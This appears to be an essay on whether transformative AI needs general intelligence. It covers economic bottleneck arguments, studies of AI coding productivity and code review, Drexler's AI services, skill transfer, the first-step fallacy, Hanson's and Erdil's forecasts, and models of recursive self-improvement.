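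The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies an argument of the economist William Baumol to the whole economy. It imagines an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't help with construction. The economy might then only double in size, because more writing can't replace the buildings people need. (If each product took half of all labor and people wanted them in fixed proportions, output would grow by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98.) Real economies have followed a similar pattern. Technology made televisions and food cheap, while healthcare and education, which are hard to speed up, took a growing share of income.

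Research has slow steps too. A biologist whose AI reads every new paper still has to fill the test tubes. The economist Matt Clancy, whom the essay quotes, compares invention to a class project where nobody can leave until everyone has finished. He concludes that automating most of the steps gives "no acceleration at all". Research may jump to a faster pace, but the slowest step then keeps it from speeding up further.

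This is probably the best economic argument for the threshold view, because it puts most of the gain in the last few tasks. But the earlier gains are not small. The essay notes that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, and at that rate a 2.7-fold rise takes about 34 years.

Under some definitions, AI could change most people's work without counting as transformative general intelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, count only AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver would not qualify, nor would robots that replaced nearly all warehouse staff. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten things that must all happen by 2043, including AI that learns faster than people (which they estimate is 40% likely) and running costs below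 $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person (16%). Multiplying their estimates for all ten gives 0.4%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, since even ten steps at 80% each would give only 11%.

### Writing code and shipping it

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers took up AI early and each stage of their work leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. For developers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, output changed like this:

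| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and at very high values they are interchangeable. In a simple model of one stage, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output

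$$Y = \left(\frac{X^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, so almost all the benefit comes from the first doubling.

Even released software may not help anyone. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and we can't tell which from the data. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without ever appearing in a marketplace.

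*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as before the announcement. Some of that rise would have happened anyway. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier records and allowed for company-wide changes, their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two other methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though these may understate a gain that grows with practice.

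Code review became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled while its reviewers grew in number by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company coped mainly by using AI to review code too. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise.

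This exposes a weakness in the 2.7 calculation, which assumes that the slow 30% of the job will stay slow. A company can reorganize the work or accept a quicker check. It is uncertain whether the checking was good enough here, because undone changes are a crude measure of quality and He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth. AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

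### Many services or one agent

If companies can hand one stage of work after another to narrow systems, those systems might eventually cover most work. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described such a future in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop and test new ones.

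That last feature addresses a weakness of the company with ten thousand narrow programs and a switchboard, which fails when a request fits none of its programs. Drexler's switchboard could have a new program built. Competent systems could then handle nearly all work without any single agent that understood everything and pursued its own goals.

A service that could build a competent system for any new task would already have much of what people mean by general intelligence. Drexler partly concedes this in his subtitle, "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence". His account is better evidence that generality doesn't have to be in a single agent than that the economy can do without generality.

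Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone make a more modest claim in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They call AI transformative if it brings practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Electricity has no intelligence, so AI could reach that level without being general. They use "radically transformative" for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. The article in The Gradient is mostly about this higher level. It says AI could matter as much as the internet and questions only whether growth will speed up dramatically, so the two sides disagree less than their use of "transformative" suggests.

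But competition may not leave the services separate. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which act for themselves will beat systems which only advise, partly because a person who has to approve every step is slow. That person accounts for the 30% in the earlier calculation, and a company that removes her can outproduce one that doesn't. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace an older version of this idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that superhuman machines would bring such advantages that people would do whatever it took to build them first. Fisher and Severini point out that this is a claim about human society, not technology, and that people who believe it have a reason to join the race.

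General models have overtaken specialized theorem provers, which supports Branwen's side. But a firm that processes ten million invoices a year doesn't need software that can prove theorems, and a small program may do the job for a hundredth of the cost. General models could well become the standard foundation while most customers buy narrow products that companies build on them.

### Whether skill carries over between jobs

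General agents have a large advantage only if what they learn in one job helps with the next. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagree about how likely this is. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can spread. An agent that books travel has to learn from its failures, many of which occur only when it makes real bookings, and customers don't want it to practice on them. Cotra, who works on forecasting AI and its risks, asks what would follow if training on games, code and simulations carried over to such jobs. A company could then train an agent in private and release it already competent at work it had never done.

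Narayanan agreed that good transfer of this kind would be evidence against his view. He said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. He also distinguished the cost of collecting data from the harm done by mistakes. A research assistant that writes a flawed report wastes some of the reader's time, while a shopping agent that buys the wrong sofa has spent someone's money. An AI might therefore have plenty of practice data for a job and still be too unreliable to do it.

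Cotra noted that outsiders can't properly test transfer unless they know what a model trained on, and ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. Results since then are mixed. Claude Fable 5.2's reported success with robot tasks it never trained for looks like transfer, if the report is confirmed. But models that excel at programming still miss details scattered across ordinary office files, although both jobs involve reading a lot of text carefully.

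A job is also a bundle of tasks, and Narayanan expects employers to keep redefining jobs around whatever AI can't do. This makes progress hard to measure. Cotra gives the example of tracking the share of open problems on GitHub that AI solves. Once AI can solve one type of problem, programmers give it all the problems of that type, so the ones left for people are those it can't solve. A survey of the work people still do could then find AI failing at most of it every year, even if that work had changed completely.

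### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI research from the 1960s onward, thought researchers kept wrongly assuming that a program that could do a little of something intelligent was the first step toward doing all of it. He called this the first-step fallacy and credited the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the idea. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated it in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) as the mistaken belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She thinks the unexpected obstacle each time has been machines' lack of common sense.

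Mitchell borrows a comparison from Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, which The Gradient also quotes: a monkey that climbs a tree could claim to be making progress toward the moon. The monkey does get nearer with every branch, and a chart of its height would show good progress until it reached the top of the tree. Nobody could predict that limit from the chart alone, because they would have to ask whether the monkey's method works where there are no branches.

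More search made chess programs better only at chess, so their gains did not lead toward general intelligence. Language models are harder to judge. The same kind of training has kept extending to new tasks, which suggests a more promising route than chess search, but it has done little to improve their ability to retain what they learn.

The fallacy concerns what one can infer from a success, so it doesn't show that general intelligence is far away. An impressive result is evidence that AGI is near only if the result was more likely in that case. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AGI within ten years. She thinks a certain result had a 50% chance of appearing by now if AGI is that close, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Once the result appears, her estimate should rise to

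$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 24\%$$

Deep Blue's victory probably justified an even smaller change in expectations about general intelligence, since faster chips and a good evaluation formula were going to beat Kasparov sooner or later, whatever happened elsewhere in AI.

Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, a blog post from late 2024, argues that people judge AI on exams and puzzles because these are easy to score, and forget about tasks like managing a room of eight-year-olds. It imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot seems about to win every event until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or had a teammate, and can only follow plans made in advance.

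A reader replied that many of the post's examples are hard for AI only because nobody has given it the necessary access. An AI can't sort out a struggling team without seeing the team's messages, but neither could a consultant. This is a fair point about some of the tasks, but it is less convincing for the post's example of a tightly plotted novel, which requires no such access.

### Hanson's small pieces

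In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. His forecast depends on his view that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements. As evidence, he cited the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, which have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and academic citations, of which a few famous papers get only a small share. If human-level AI instead depended on one sudden breakthrough that could come at any time in the next few centuries, he thought the chance would be perhaps 1 in 200 each year, which is enough to worry about.

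On that view, a field that has taken decades to get halfway is very unlikely to finish in the next five years. Suppose the remaining half takes 60 years on average. If it needs a single breakthrough, the chance of finishing within five years is about 8%. If it needs three breakthroughs, arriving independently at an average of one every 20 years, the chance is about 0.2%. If it needs sixty small ones, at an average of one a year, the chance is practically zero.

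The argument is sound if the pace stays the same, but that is a strong assumption. If progress began 60 years ago and its speed has doubled every ten years, each decade brings slightly more progress than all the earlier decades combined, so the second half takes only about ten years. Harder problems later on could cancel out this acceleration, so a forecaster has to estimate both effects rather than just double the time taken so far.

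Hanson's estimate looks much weaker now than it did in 2019, though nobody has refuted it. He relied partly on experienced researchers, and said he would be very surprised to find one who thought AI was almost there. Second Thoughts reports that by late 2024 Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher who runs Anthropic, expected AGI within a few years. Amodei also had a commercial interest in AI. Hanson saw nothing unusual in the AI boom of 2019 either, but the systems that followed can do far more kinds of task well than those of any earlier boom. His belief that progress comes in small pieces has held up better, since much of it came from many modest improvements to data, training and hardware, though these arrived much faster than he expected.

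### Forecasting tasks that AI can't do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues against extrapolating at all for tasks that AI can barely attempt. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could do at the time. It omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text, all of which had become central by 2025.

His main target is a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The calculation takes the roughly 20% of tasks open to language models and assumes that automating 23% of those would pay, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Each would cost about 15% less, so the same money would buy about 17.6% more, and

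$$0.046 \times 0.176 \approx 0.8\%$$

which is close to the published figure. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better versions of the language models of the day. His objection is that the 20% won't stay at 20%.

He prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation is enough. By his estimate, developers already have the computing power and data for most tasks, and lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's. Finding it might take from about $10^{30}$ calculations, roughly the most that people may have used so far, to $10^{45}$, a generous limit on what evolution could have used. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in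 the model.

The result is only as reliable as its assumptions, which vary enormously. Erdil puts the brain at about $10^{15}$ calculations a second, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$, at least a hundred thousand times as many. Much of their pessimism about running costs comes from this higher estimate. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but reasoning from the brain hasn't yet produced agreement about when to expect it.

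Erdil's argument also weakens the case for excitement. If present abilities are a poor guide to what AI will do in ten years, then so is a spectacular result in one field, and Dreyfus would have agreed on that point.

### AI that helps to build AI

A narrow system that doesn't resemble general intelligence could bring it closer by helping researchers build better AI. AI that writes software, for example, is directly useful to people who develop AI.

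In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. These findings fit together better than they might seem to. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. (Claude presumably also helps with the other 74%, so the true effect could be larger.)

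Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such help would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times r \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are estimated to have tripled each year, so the return is 1. The 6.5 is the number of points models gain on Epoch's capabilities index when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The unknown is *r*, the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The condition requires *r* to exceed about 15%.

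For a rough estimate, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that gave programmers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with a newer model. Spread over 16 points, that gives

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

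I would not rely on the gap between the rough estimate of 9% and the threshold of 15%, because the inputs are so uncertain. One of the listed estimates is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that number and the same research effort, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the rough estimate.

Self-sustaining progress may also be hard to recognize. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it somewhat like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that shows whether each improvement leads to more or less improvement in the next generation of AI. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1. So neither Anthropic's failure to find a doubling nor its 26% figure settles whether progress is self-sustaining.

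Bottlenecks also limit AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, training would still need half as much as before, and the gains would stop there. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Experiments need computing power too, and in 2024 they accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on research computing, so a laboratory with unlimited ideas would still have to wait for chips.

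They also think an acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities, such as software and mathematics, where a program can check the results. AI could then get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at managing a project or understanding a customer. But they think a narrow acceleration could become broad. A system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from a few examples and update their weights while in use. An AI without general intelligence would then have fixed one of the main weaknesses that keep current models from having it.
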